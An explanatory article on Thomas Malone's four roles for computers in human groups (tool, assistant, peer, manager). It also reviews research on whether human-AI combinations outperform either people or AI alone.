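# Thomas W. Malone on computers as tools, assistants, peers and managers

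## The four roles a computer can play in a human group

Thomas W. Malone is a management professor at MIT's Sloan School and the founding director of MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence. He is a scholar of organizations rather than an AI safety researcher. According to his faculty page, MIT Sloan's *Thomas W. Malone*, he studies how people can design new kinds of organization around information technology. In his book *Superminds* (May 2018), Malone argued that groups of people have produced almost all human achievements and that computers can make those groups smarter. He describes four roles a computer can play in such a group: tool, assistant, peer and manager.

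### Superminds and what makes them intelligent

Malone set out the scheme briefly in an article published the same month, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Human-Computer ‘Superminds’ Are Redefining the Future of Work*. He defines a supermind as a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent, such as a company, market, democracy or scientific community. The individuals can be people, computers or a mixture. Kara Miller, who interviewed Malone for a later podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, gave the example of a Starbucks at 7:45 on a Tuesday morning, where baristas, screens and phone orders together produce far more than any one person could.

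Malone takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals, and an onlooker cannot always know what a group's goals are. Whether the group seems intelligent depends on the goals the onlooker attributes to it. For example, a market that moves grain to the highest bidder seems intelligent to someone who thinks that is its purpose, but much less so to someone who thinks its purpose is to feed the hungry.

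Collective intelligence is a supermind's ability to achieve goals, though for many years Malone used the phrase for the group itself. He explained the change to two Deloitte consultants, Guszcza and Schwartz (2019), in *Superminds*, an interview that shares its title with his book. He and his colleagues built a kind of IQ test for groups and found that one statistical factor predicts a group's results across many kinds of task. Malone called the factor's correlation with members' individual intelligence "only moderate" in 2019, and weak in a later interview, Asian Management Insights' *Superminds at Work* (2024). Groups tended to score higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and when one or two people did not dominate the conversation. Groups with more women also did better, an effect that skill at reading emotions mostly explained.

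Malone uses two more terms to separate what machines can do from what people can do. Specialized intelligence is the ability to achieve specific goals in a given environment. General intelligence, which he also calls versatility, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in different environments. His usual example in 2018 was that the IBM Watson program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* could not play tic-tac-toe. He considered every AI system of the time specialized and thought general AI was probably decades away. The example has dated more than the definitions. In 2024 Malone told Asian Management Insights that ChatGPT could converse intelligently about "an amazing range of topics", which is hard to reconcile with a machine that does one thing.

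Computers can also help a group without being intelligent, by connecting its members. Malone calls this hyperconnectivity. Malone, Rus and Laubacher (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, define it as linking people with one another, and often with computers, on a far larger scale and in richer ways than was possible before. For example, Wikipedia's software mostly stores and passes on what people write, but it lets strangers all over the world work on the same encyclopedia.

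### From humans in the loop to computers in the group

People who worry about automation often ask for "humans in the loop". Malone dislikes the assumptions behind the phrase. He told Guszcza and Schwartz that it usually means computers will do almost everything and some people should be around in case something goes wrong. He also thinks it suggests one person sitting with one computer.

Malone prefers to talk about "computers in the group". Groups of people already do nearly everything, from inventing language to making the turkey sandwiches he usually has for lunch, so the designer's job is to find the places in an existing group where a computer would help. He borrows part of the idea from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who described the mind as a "society" of specialized parts whose joint activity amounts to intelligence. In Malone's version, some of the parts are people and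 others are machines, so a group can become more intelligent long before any single machine has general intelligence.

Malone describes the roles a computer can play in a group in terms of the roles people already have toward one another at work, and he orders them by control. People have the most control when the computer is only a tool. The computer has more control as an assistant, still more as a peer, and the most as a manager.

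### Tools and assistants

A tool gives its user a capability they lack alone, and the user directs and monitors it throughout. Malone's examples are the hammer, the lawn mower and, for information, the spreadsheet, which does little beyond what its user tells it to do. Groups also use tools such as email and the web, which mainly carry information between people with hardly any "intelligent" processing. Malone expects many of the most important future tools to be of this kind. They would raise a group's collective intelligence by improving communication, whereas a spreadsheet raises one analyst's specialized intelligence.

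An assistant can work without constant attention and takes some initiative toward goals that a person has set. It may also have information the person lacks. Autocorrect on a phone, for example, changes words without being asked and sometimes makes absurd mistakes.

Malone's fuller example, from 2018, is the software at the online clothing retailer Stitch Fix. Customers fill out detailed questionnaires about their style, size and price preferences, and machine-learning algorithms use the answers to select promising items. Because jeans are hard to fit, the software looks for pairs that other customers with similar measurements kept. A human stylist then chooses the final five items for the shipment. The stylist can consider things the software had not learned to handle, such as whether the customer needs an outfit for a baby shower or a business meeting. In June 2026 Stitch Fix still described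 its service as a combination of expert stylists with AI and recommendation algorithms, but that description is company publicity and does not show how much of the choosing the stylists still do.

### Peers and managers

A peer works alongside the people in the group and does the same kind of work. A stock trader may buy from or sell to an automated trading program without knowing it, and the program need not contain much AI. In Malone's own experiment on American football, algorithms traded predictions with people, and he counts those algorithms as peers too. In the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast, Miller relays another of Malone's examples, the self-driving car, which shares the road with human drivers.

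Malone's office example is AI Jim, the claims chatbot of the New York insurer Lemonade. Customers report a loss by texting it. If a claim falls within set parameters, AI Jim pays it almost immediately, and otherwise passes it to a human colleague to finish.

Lemonade has taken automation much further since Malone wrote about it in 2018. On its investor page, Lemonade (2026) reports that it processes claims instantly and has fewer employees than four years ago, with more than 2.5 times the premiums. The cost of handling claims was 7% of earned premium in the third quarter of 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q3 Net Loss of $37.5 Million* (2025), and the company credited AI with a "near tripling of claims handling efficiency". By the second quarter of 2026, that cost had fallen to a record low of 5%. Quartr's *Lemonade (LMND) Investor presentation summary* reports that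 more than half of claims are automated, which would leave a sizable share for people. These numbers come from what Lemonade tells its investors and measure cost and speed, so they are not evidence that software decides claims well. They do support the narrower point that a machine can do a claims handler's job alongside human claims handlers, and that Malone's example has outlasted many corporate chatbots of the 2010s.

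Managers delegate tasks, give directions, evaluate work and coordinate what others do. In Malone's scheme, a machine that manages people in these ways is an automated manager. The idea alarms some people, so he gives examples that people already accept. Traffic lights direct traffic at busy intersections, as police officers once did, and automated call routers assign work to call center employees. He also cites CrowdForge, an experimental system that divided the writing of encyclopedia articles among online workers.

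In 2019, Malone used Foldit, a system that helps scientists discover new ways of folding protein molecules, as an example of a computer doing the evaluating part of a manager's job. People propose three-dimensional shapes for a molecule, and the computer calculates each shape's potential energy, which measures how good the proposal is. Malone said that people were then better than computers at coming up with new folds, while computers were much better at evaluating them. He calls the computer a kind of manager because it evaluates people's work.

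### One claims office, four roles

Malone's examples involve different machines in different trades, which makes it hard to see what changes from one role to the next. To keep the machine the same, suppose an insurance office installs a single AI model that can read claim forms and photographs, look up policies and write messages. A customer reports that a burst pipe has ruined her kitchen. The office could use the model in any of the four roles.

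| Role of the model | Who starts the work | Who decides the claim | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The adjuster, who opens the file and asks the model to add up repair bills or find a clause in the policy | The adjuster | The adjuster, who reads each answer as it arrives |
| Assistant | The model, which collects the documents, asks the customer for a missing receipt and drafts a payment | The adjuster, who accepts, changes or rejects the draft | The adjuster, before any money goes out |
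| Peer | The model, which takes claims from the same queue as the adjusters | The model, within limits that the office has set; adjusters decide their own claims and any the model refers | A human supervisor, who samples finished claims from the model and the adjusters alike |
| Manager | The model, which assigns the claim to an adjuster and sets a deadline | The adjuster who receives it | The model, which scores the decision and can send the file back |

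The software is identical in every row. The office changes only the model's permissions: what it may start without a request, what it may decide without approval, and whose work it may judge. An office in 2018 could hardly have run this experiment because, as Malone stressed, AI then consisted of separate programs for separate problems. With a general-purpose model, choosing a role is mostly a decision about how to organize the office.

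The table also shows a complication in the control ordering. As a peer, the model settles some claims by itself but does not direct the adjusters' work. As a manager, it settles no claims. The adjuster decides the customer's kitchen claim, but no longer decides which files to take, how fast to work or what counts as a good decision. People therefore have less control over their own work when the model is a manager than when it is a peer, but more control over the claims. Malone does not separate these two kinds of control. His ordering fits best as a ranking of how much say the human members keep over their own work. Even this reading needs some care, since a traffic light can make a driver wait but has no influence over where she is going.

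Someone also has to choose the payment limits, deadlines and scoring rules. Malone wrote in 2018 that people always take part in developing software, deciding when to use it and dealing with what goes wrong. He went further in Asian Management Insights, predicting that people would probably keep setting goals for computers and judging the results, so that "people will often be managers of computers". A computer can manage some people in an office while others manage it. The model in the bottom row manages the adjusters, and the head of claims supervises the model and can rewrite its rules or switch it off.

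### Where the labels slip

A role describes a machine's relationship to particular people, not how clever the machine is. A traffic light on a timer manages thousands of drivers a day, while a model that can discuss insurance law is a tool if an adjuster only asks it to add up bills. Greater ability makes more roles feasible, but somebody in the organization still decides which one to use, so machines won't necessarily move from tool to manager as they improve, even though the four roles sound like a career ladder.

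The roles are not sharply separated. Malone acknowledges in his MIT Sloan Management Review article that a text-message platform is mostly a tool but acts as an assistant when it corrects spelling without being asked. The distinction between assistants and peers is equally unclear in his examples. Jim Guszcza, one of the Deloitte interviewers, described algorithms for insurance underwriters and claims adjusters. The computer completes the simplest cases itself, a person may have to clarify some of the inputs in intermediate cases, and a person supplies context and judgment in complex ones. Malone called this "a great example of an assistant", but he calls AI Jim a peer even though it also completes simple claims and leaves harder ones to people.

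One could still distinguish assistants from peers by asking whose cases they handle. Deloitte's software might work through an adjuster's files on the adjuster's behalf, while AI Jim deals with customers directly and has its own caseload. That distinction is reasonable, but Malone did not make it in the interview, and an office could change a system's role just by changing the name on a form. The answers to the table's three questions (who starts, who decides, who checks) describe either system more definitely than the word "assistant" or "peer" does.

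AI Jim also fits poorly with Malone's preference for "computers in the group." The software pays routine claims and people handle the ones it cannot, which is close to what he says "humans in the loop" usually means. The two phrases describe different starting points for a designer, but both can lead to the same division of work. If the automated share of claims at Lemonade keeps growing, the older phrase, "humans in the loop," will describe the company better than Malone's.

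Malone's most doubtful classification is that of Foldit as a manager. Foldit calculates an energy for a shape that a person has proposed, just as a spreadsheet, which Malone calls a tool, calculates a profit for a proposed budget. He treats Foldit differently because its score evaluates people's work, and evaluation is something managers do. But a bathroom scale evaluates a diet in the same sense. A score becomes managerial when it affects what happens to the person who gets it, such as which task they do next or whether their work is accepted. Foldit is a tool if a player uses the energy score only to improve her own design, but Malone's word "manager" starts to fit if a laboratory uses the score to decide whose designs go forward.

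## Why Malone expects the most value from people and machines together

The four roles describe how a computer can join a group. Malone's reason for keeping people in the group is that people and computers together will be able to do things neither can do alone, and that these new things will usually be worth more than the savings from replacing workers. He bases this on claims about groups, intelligence, past automation and communication.

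### The argument

Malone argues that people have achieved almost everything in groups. Even Einstein's breakthroughs, he writes in MIT Sloan Management Review, rested on vast amounts of earlier work by others. Malone would therefore compare a group that includes computers with the same group without them, rather than one person with one machine.

He also thinks that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes little sense to ask whether computers are smarter than people overall. He told Guszcza and Schwartz that there may be as many kinds of intelligence as there are species. In MIT Sloan's *AI Expert Spotlight*, he calls today's AI a new "species" that is better than humans at some things and worse at others. Computers are far better at arithmetic, for example. In 2019 he expected people to stay ahead for the foreseeable future in general intelligence, in dealing with other people, and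 in physical work in unpredictable places, such as the cabinet under an old sink. One job can need the abilities of both people and computers. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, a January 2021 interview, Malone suggested that AI could estimate the risk that a credit card charge is fraudulent while a person decides whether to believe the customer's explanation.

Malone draws on Minsky's "society of mind" to argue that such different abilities can add up to an intelligent whole. In *Superminds*, he illustrates the idea with Watson, the *Jeopardy!* program. One clue required naming the president under whom the US fully recognized Communist China. Some of Watson's thousands of small software agents proposed presidents' names, others searched reference works, and others weighed the evidence and in effect voted for Jimmy Carter, the correct answer. No single agent could have competed on the show. Malone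 argues that some of the agents in such a system could just as well be people, so groups don't need to wait for general AI.

Malone argues that automation has created the most economic value when it let people do something new. In the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast, he gives the example of Amazon. Online retail needed the internet and databases, but also a new way of organizing a store, and he thinks inventing new kinds of organization may matter even more than inventing the technology. Many companies instead use computers to do the old work with fewer employees. Malone and colleagues call the results "so-so technologies," a term from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. These technologies, such as automated phone menus and self-checkout kiosks, raise productivity only a little, often lower quality, and shift some of the employee's former work to the customer.

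Figures in the same brief complicate this contrast. About 40% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1900 and less than 2% in 2000, and output per farm worker grew nearly fifteenfold in the second half of the century. Tractors replaced people at work they had done for thousands of years, and the results were much better than so-so. Replacing a worker is a poor use of technology when the machine is barely better, but it can pay enormously when the machine is much better. Malone's economic case for combining people and machines therefore gets weaker as machines improve.

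Hyperconnectivity is less exposed to that problem because its gains come from linking human minds. Malone thinks people underrate it. He told Guszcza and Schwartz that people can easily imagine a machine as smart as a person, though it is hard to build, while hyperconnected groups are easier to build than to imagine. Cheap communication also changes which kinds of group are practical. A hierarchy needs only a few links, since problems go up and directions come down. A vote requires someone to inform everybody, collect their opinions and count them, which is one reason democracies hold elections only every few years. With computers, a company could cheaply hold votes on some decisions it now leaves to managers. Malone and colleagues acknowledge that the same links can spread misinformation and extremist beliefs.

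### Malone's forecasts about general AI

Malone assumed that, for a long time to come, people would be the only members of a group with general intelligence. In 2018 he thought general AI was probably "quite a few decades" away, and in 2020 he, Rus and Laubacher wrote that it was probably still many decades away. They relied on a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012. In those predictions, both experts and non-experts tended to expect general AI in 15 to 25 years, whenever they made the prediction. That is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it doesn't favor a long forecast, such as "many decades", over a short one.

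He also compared machines with an ordinary five-year-old, who could talk sensibly about more topics than any computer in 2018 and could also walk, pick up oddly shaped objects and tell when people were sad or angry. The point about conversation is now out of date, because a single general-purpose model in late 2026 can discuss almost any subject. It can also complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. By Malone's definition, such a model has a good deal of general intelligence, so designers can no longer assume that people will supply the general intelligence and machines the specialized kind.

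The part about physical skill has held up better. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, a study from Malone's center, estimated that 72% of the market value of AI systems is in work with information and only 12% in physical work. These figures measure customer spending, though, and the best robots may be able to do more than customers yet pay for.

Malone was more wrong about timing than about what machines could eventually do. He told Guszcza and Schwartz that he gets frustrated when people say computers will never be really creative or never have deep interpersonal skills. The 2020 brief likewise rejected every claim of this kind that its authors knew of.

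He does not appear to have published a new date for general AI in 2025 or 2026. His recent work offers a way to make predictions without one. Cai and colleagues arranged about 40,000 work activities in a family tree and placed 13,275 AI applications and 20.8 million robots on it. A researcher can assume that AI will get better at a broad activity and then trace the effects on the specific tasks beneath it. If AI can write, for example, it can probably write reports and emails, though perhaps not a deeply personal love letter. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the October study from Malone's research group, warns that findings about earlier AI systems may not apply to newer ones.

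Some time after ChatGPT came out, Malone told MIT CSAIL Alliances that he had expected it to be easy to combine people and computers in ways that hugely improved performance. He had found it "a lot harder than I thought." He still believed that the right combinations could be very powerful, but said that designers need new theories or guidelines for finding them.

### What people still add

Even if machines now have much of the general intelligence that Malone thought only people had, people may still improve the results. Bove (2026), in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, reported in April that AI's work in the MIT test was mostly just "minimally sufficient". Models have improved since then, and this finding doesn't show how much a person would improve the work.

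Controlled experiments can test that question more directly. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) used a word-guessing task that is fairly open-ended but has an objective score. Mixed groups of people and AI agents did better than groups of only people or only AI, and both the people and the agents changed their strategies in mixed groups. This is what Malone's theory predicts, though word guessing is very different from running a company.

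### A group need not include people

Malone's argument about the power of groups gives a reason to build them, but even with this evidence it doesn't show that people will stay in them. He told Guszcza and Schwartz that a supermind could consist only of computers, or of bees or bacteria. An engineer could therefore accept everything he says about groups and still build a team of AI agents with no people in it. The society of mind doesn't show that people will stay either. Every agent in Watson was software, and Malone expected that general AI, when it came, would combine many specialized kinds of machine intelligence.

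People are worth including in a group only if they add something another machine would not. Li and colleagues tested a version of this idea by combining different AI systems. This reproduced some of the benefit of a mixed human-AI group, but the groups with people still did better. So people helped partly because they differed from the AI, and adding a different AI could provide some of that benefit. Only further testing can show how much of people's remaining advantage will last, and the answer may change with each generation of models.

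Malone also points out that Google Search and ChatGPT would be nearly worthless without the vast amount of text people put on the internet. This matters when deciding who deserves credit or payment, but a model that learned from claims adjusters' past writing doesn't necessarily need an adjuster for the next claim.

Malone's fallback argument is that people will want other people to do some things even if machines can do everything better and more cheaply. Audiences still go to see live actors when they could watch a higher-quality performance on television. He is pretty sure that a machine could move a football down a field better than a human team, but he doubts that the game would be as entertaining. He also thinks people will want human company. These are good examples, but they support a different claim. His original argument was that groups of people and machines would be more capable,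 while the fallback is that customers will sometimes prefer a less capable human. That preference may protect the jobs of actors, athletes and some nurses, but few customers care whether a person adds up their repair bills.

Some work may also stay with people because it involves authority. Cai and colleagues found no AI applications in their software data for several such activities, including authorizing and giving orders, and they suggest human preferences, concerns about accountability and organizational norms as possible reasons. A company may want a person to approve a large payment because someone has to answer for it, even if software would choose equally well. The data came from a website that lists AI applications, so it shows what developers advertise better than what organizations do internally. Still, accountability affects more kinds of work than a taste for live theater does,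 because it applies to ordinary offices.

### Designing from the group outward

Malone advises designers to start with the group and its goal, then ask what the group must do to reach that goal. He divides intelligent work into five processes: creating possibilities for action, deciding among them, sensing the outside world, remembering the past and learning from experience. The designer assigns each part of each process to the person or machine that does it better.

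Malone's longest example is a hypothetical one about strategic planning at Procter & Gamble, the maker of Pantene shampoo and Tide detergent. Large companies usually leave such plans to senior executives, their staff and some consultants. Malone would involve far more people and let machines do some of the thinking, though he had no reason to believe the company worked this way.

| Process | What people do | What computers do |
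|---|---|---|
| Create | Employees at any level propose strategies and improve one another's | Run linked online contests for each brand, each business unit and the whole company |
| Decide | Engineers judge feasibility, operations managers estimate costs, and traders bet on demand | Run the markets and collect the evaluations |
| Sense | Analysts interpret what the numbers leave out | Analyze online comments, price experiments and data from sensors in stores |
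| Remember | Planners discard silly suggestions and develop useful ones | Suggest strategies that worked elsewhere, with a template for each |
| Learn | Experts evaluate proposals | Learn to predict the experts' evaluations and take over the routine ones |

The contests could produce ideas that senior executives would miss. Malone imagines young employees proposing makeup formulated for individual customers who upload selfies. If that worked, software could suggest customizing other products. Procter & Gamble once developed a way to print words and pictures on Pringles potato chips, so the software might propose chips printed with the customer's own images.

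To estimate demand, the company could use a prediction market, in which people trade shares in forecasts. For example, a share might pay $1 if Pantene's annual sales fall between $1.8 billion and $1.9 billion, and nothing otherwise. If the share costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 40% values it at 40 cents and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, while a trader who thinks the chance is 20% has a reason to sell. The price is therefore a rough estimate of the probability, here about 30%, based on what many people know.

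In Malone's "learning loops," the division of work between people and computers changes over time. Experts at first evaluate every strategy by hand. Procter & Gamble, for example, generally competes on quality, so its experts usually reject plans to compete on low prices. A machine-learning program detects the pattern and begins to suggest rejecting such plans. If the experts agree often enough, the program starts filtering out low-price plans by itself. In the long run, Malone expects people and computers to generate and evaluate millions of possible strategies this way, with computers doing more and more of the work and human managers choosing from the few most promising options.

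Malone doesn't discuss one weakness of the loop, which is that the program learns what experts usually say, and this may differ from what would work. If a recession made a cheap shampoo a good idea, the filter could remove the proposal before anyone saw it. Malone elsewhere wants the system to rescue strange ideas that most people would dismiss, as many dismissed personal computers in the 1970s, but a filter trained on experts' usual judgments would tend to remove such ideas. The company could reduce the problem by sending experts a random sample of the rejected plans.

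The table is also dated, because a general-purpose model can now propose strategies, criticize them and estimate their costs, all of which Malone assigned mainly to people. His rule of giving work to whichever does it better, person or machine, still makes sense, but a company would have to reapply it whenever the models improved. The rule also doesn't guarantee a better group, because someone has to decide in each case whether to trust the person's judgment or the machine's. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence reports that human-AI combinations often make worse decisions than the better of the two alone, though they show more promise in creative work.

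### Supermind Design and Supermind Ideator

Malone's center turned this way of thinking into a method called Supermind Design, a set of "moves", or questions that a designer asks about a problem. For any problem, the designer can ask what its parts are, what it is a part of, and what it is like. Other moves are specifically for designing groups. With "cognify", the designer asks how the five processes could help, and with "technify", how technology could help.

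The "Groupify" move means asking which kind of group could solve a problem: a hierarchy, a democracy, a market, a community or an "ecosystem", Malone's word for a group in which the most powerful members get their way. He went through a similar exercise with fake news in 2019. Markets could deal with it alone, which he said had not worked very well, governments could regulate it, or a community could deal with it by having widely respected organizations rate the credibility of news sources online. The move makes it harder to settle on the first kind of organization that comes to mind, though it doesn't pick the best answer. According to Malone and colleagues, the method helped a large pharmaceutical company design a system for detecting and treating adult depression in Japan with AI, social media and human facilitators.

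Supermind Ideator is software that applies the moves automatically. Rick, Giacomelli and colleagues built it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and describe it in *Supermind Ideator* (2023). A user types in a problem and chooses whether to explore the problem or possible solutions, and the software sends the model a prepared prompt for each move. For some moves, the researchers also trained the model further on about 1,600 case studies of innovative organizations. The user then rates the ideas and saves the good ones. The model can make up examples, such as one about a Swiss logistics company that used crowdsourcing to retrain workers, so the interface labels such ideas as possibly fictitious. Rick and colleagues consider these inventions more useful than harmful because the purpose is to stimulate the user's thinking.

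They tried an early version on 40 professionals in sessions of about 45 minutes. Most liked it, and one consultant said it did in five minutes what might take a day to organize as a workshop. Another participant complained that it kept trying to make a process more efficient when the real solution lay upstream. These reactions to a demonstration did not measure whether people had better ideas.

In an experiment, Heyman, Rick and colleagues (2024), in *Supermind Ideator*, compared people using Ideator, people using ChatGPT and people working alone. The Ideator users produced significantly more innovative ideas than either of the other groups. The researchers concluded that "scaffolding", meaning prompts and an interface that guide the user through a creative method, adds substantially to the benefit of a language model. The comparison with ChatGPT suggests that how people work with a model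 matters as well as whether they have one.

The thinking behind Ideator implies that stranger ideas are more useful, but that is less clear. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence also built DesignAID, which uses AI to generate images for designers, and tested it with 87 designers. According to the center's *Generative AI and Collective Intelligence*, the designers found the generated images more inspirational, enjoyable and useful than those from a Pinterest image search. However, making the ideas behind the images highly diverse made the images only somewhat more inspirational and no more enjoyable or useful.

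The Ideator experiment supports Malone's advice on design more than his prediction that people will remain valuable. The center's own researchers ran it, and it measured how innovative the ideas were but not whether an organization could make them work. Its comparisons with ChatGPT users and people working alone also don't show how good Ideator's ideas would have been if nobody had chosen or improved them.

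## Whether people with AI outperform the better of the two alone

The Ideator experiment had no AI-only group, so it did not make the comparison that critics of human-AI teams rely on. They argue that where a machine is better than a person, letting the person overrule it makes the result worse, so the machine should do that work alone.

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) say they expect AI alone to provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, in five kinds of mental work, from questioning patients to managing chronic diseases. They think a doctor who checks for the AI's errors is likely to add more errors than she removes. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes their evidence. In one study,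 OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In a randomized trial, diabetes patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

Emanuel and colleagues doubt that doctors will learn to defer to a better machine, though in principle they could. People often override algorithms even when they know the algorithms are more accurate, and highly trained experts do it most. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to correct it.

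The essay concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of its authors have a financial interest in AI medicine: Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. But the essay's claim about overruling draws on a 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Malone wrote with two others.

### Augmentation and synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, distinguishes human augmentation from human-AI synergy. Augmentation means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone (HAI > H). Synergy means that the person with AI performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone (HAI > max(H, AI)). Here H, AI and HAI are the average scores of the person, the AI and the combination.

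To compare experiments that use different scales, the researchers calculate Hedges' g. For synergy, it is the combined score minus the higher of the two solo scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary:

g = (HAI − max(H, AI)) / standard deviation

A correction then shrinks the result slightly when the experiment had few participants. If the combination averages 69 points, the better of the two alone averages 73, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about −0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For augmentation, the formula subtracts the person's solo score instead.

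An organization that has to keep a person involved, for legal or safety reasons, mainly needs to know about augmentation. One that is free to choose needs to know about synergy, because without it the person or the machine alone could do better.

### The 2024 results

Vaccaro and colleagues found 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported all three scores. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since many experiments compared several conditions. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large gain of 0.64 (augmentation). But they did slightly worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, with an average effect of −0.23 (synergy).

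Results varied widely around the average. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat both the person and the machine in 44% of comparisons. Synergy averaged +0.46 when the person was better alone and −0.54 when the AI was. The AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons, so the overall loss partly reflects which tasks and systems researchers chose to study. Improvements in AI could also turn gains into losses, as AI becomes better than people at tasks where people are now better.

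The contrast is clear in a set of experiments that used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

The AI was wrong on 27% of the cases in both tasks. People's changes to its answers raised accuracy by 17 percentage points with the birds but lowered it by 4 with the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who score little better than chance can't tell which of its answers to reject. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, so nearly all of them depended on this judgment.

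That explanation is still a hypothesis. People who know birds also have more knowledge to add, so they might have improved on the AI even if they were no better at deciding when to trust it.

### The 2026 results

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI and shares almost no papers with the earlier review. Its run of October 26, 2026 combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Augmentation averaged 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI alone, and synergy averaged −0.35 across those 171.

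The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that human-AI teams have become worse. The 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably (−0.39 to −0.07 in 2024, −0.52 to −0.18 in 2026), and without eight outlying experiments the new average is −0.20. Still, teams have now done worse on average than the better of the two alone in two nearly separate sets of experiments with different kinds of AI, so the result is hard to attribute to the limitations of older systems.

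AI agents did nearly all of the review's work. They started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews, then followed citations to and from each paper they accepted, which brought in 15,495 records. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, read titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. Another, running on GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted their averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. The process repeats on a schedule, so the estimates will change as journals publish more experiments.

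The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also had an agent running on another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, check 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, where the disagreements came from papers it couldn't open. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is reassuring, but as many as one paper in ten could contain errors even if a sample of 30 has none, and different models can make the same mistake.

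The agents accepted only peer-reviewed papers in English, and peer review takes months, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger augmentation, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished and that the augmentation estimate of 0.53 is too high. The synergy estimate showed no significant sign of this problem, but it depends on the few experiments that also tested the AI alone.

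### When the AI repeats what a person already knows

A mathematical model from another MIT group offers one explanation for why people misuse good advice. Suppose an insurance adjuster sees a brown stain in a photograph of a flooded kitchen and suspects that the leak is old. Her office's AI analyzes the photograph and reports an old leak because of the same stain. If the adjuster treats this as an independent second opinion, she becomes more confident even though she has no new evidence.

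Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, the person and the AI each have a set of clues about a question with two possible answers. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who ignores the overlap simply adds up the evidence:

total evidence = her own evidence + trust × the AI's evidence

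Positive evidence favors one answer and negative evidence the other. Trust is 1 if she takes the AI's evidence at face value and less than 1 if she discounts it. Clues that she and the AI both have count twice in this sum.

Suppose a person is right 76% of the time on her own, trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap. If the overlap is 90%, the formulas imply that she and the AI together outperform either alone only when the AI is between about 74% and 77% accurate. A less accurate AI would make her worse than she was alone, and a more accurate one would do better without her. If the overlap is 50%, no AI makes her worse, and the pair does best until the AI is about 82% accurate. An AI trained to notice what people miss could therefore be more useful to them than an equally accurate one that duplicates what they notice.

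In the model, distrust keeps people from counting weak, repetitive advice twice, but it also makes them underuse good advice, so the AI alone overtakes the pair sooner. A person who allowed for the overlap correctly and gave the AI the right weight would never do worse than she or the AI would alone, and would do better than both as long as she had clues the AI lacked. With that condition, the model supports Malone's belief that such gains are possible.

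Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI's response, then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Workers with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored 79.5%, about the same as that model's 78.7% alone.

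Double counting can't explain much of the shortfall with GPT-4o, because the estimated overlap was only about 7%. Distrust was the larger problem, as workers gave the AI's evidence roughly a quarter of the weight it deserved. In a simulation, Kong and colleagues replaced the workers' choices with a rule that followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers. Accuracy rose to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. The same kind of rule made results 1.4 points worse with Llama, apparently because the workers, unlike the rule, could read Llama's reasoning and spot bad answers.

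Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, describes a possible use of the model in radiology. If a radiologist is likely to take the AI's agreement as proof that a wrong diagnosis is correct, the software could show her how uncertain the AI is and prompt her to look for other evidence.

### Dividing the work

The two reviews also looked for features of experiments that went with better results.

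| Feature | Vaccaro and colleagues, mostly older AI | *AutoAnalysis*, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Synergy of −0.27 for decisions and +0.19 for creating content, though the gain could be chance | The AI's lead over people was concentrated in decisions; the two were closer in creating content |
| Explanations from the AI | No significant difference | More augmentation |
| Division of labor | Synergy of +0.22 with it and −0.24 without it, but only four effect sizes had it and the difference could be chance | More augmentation and more synergy |

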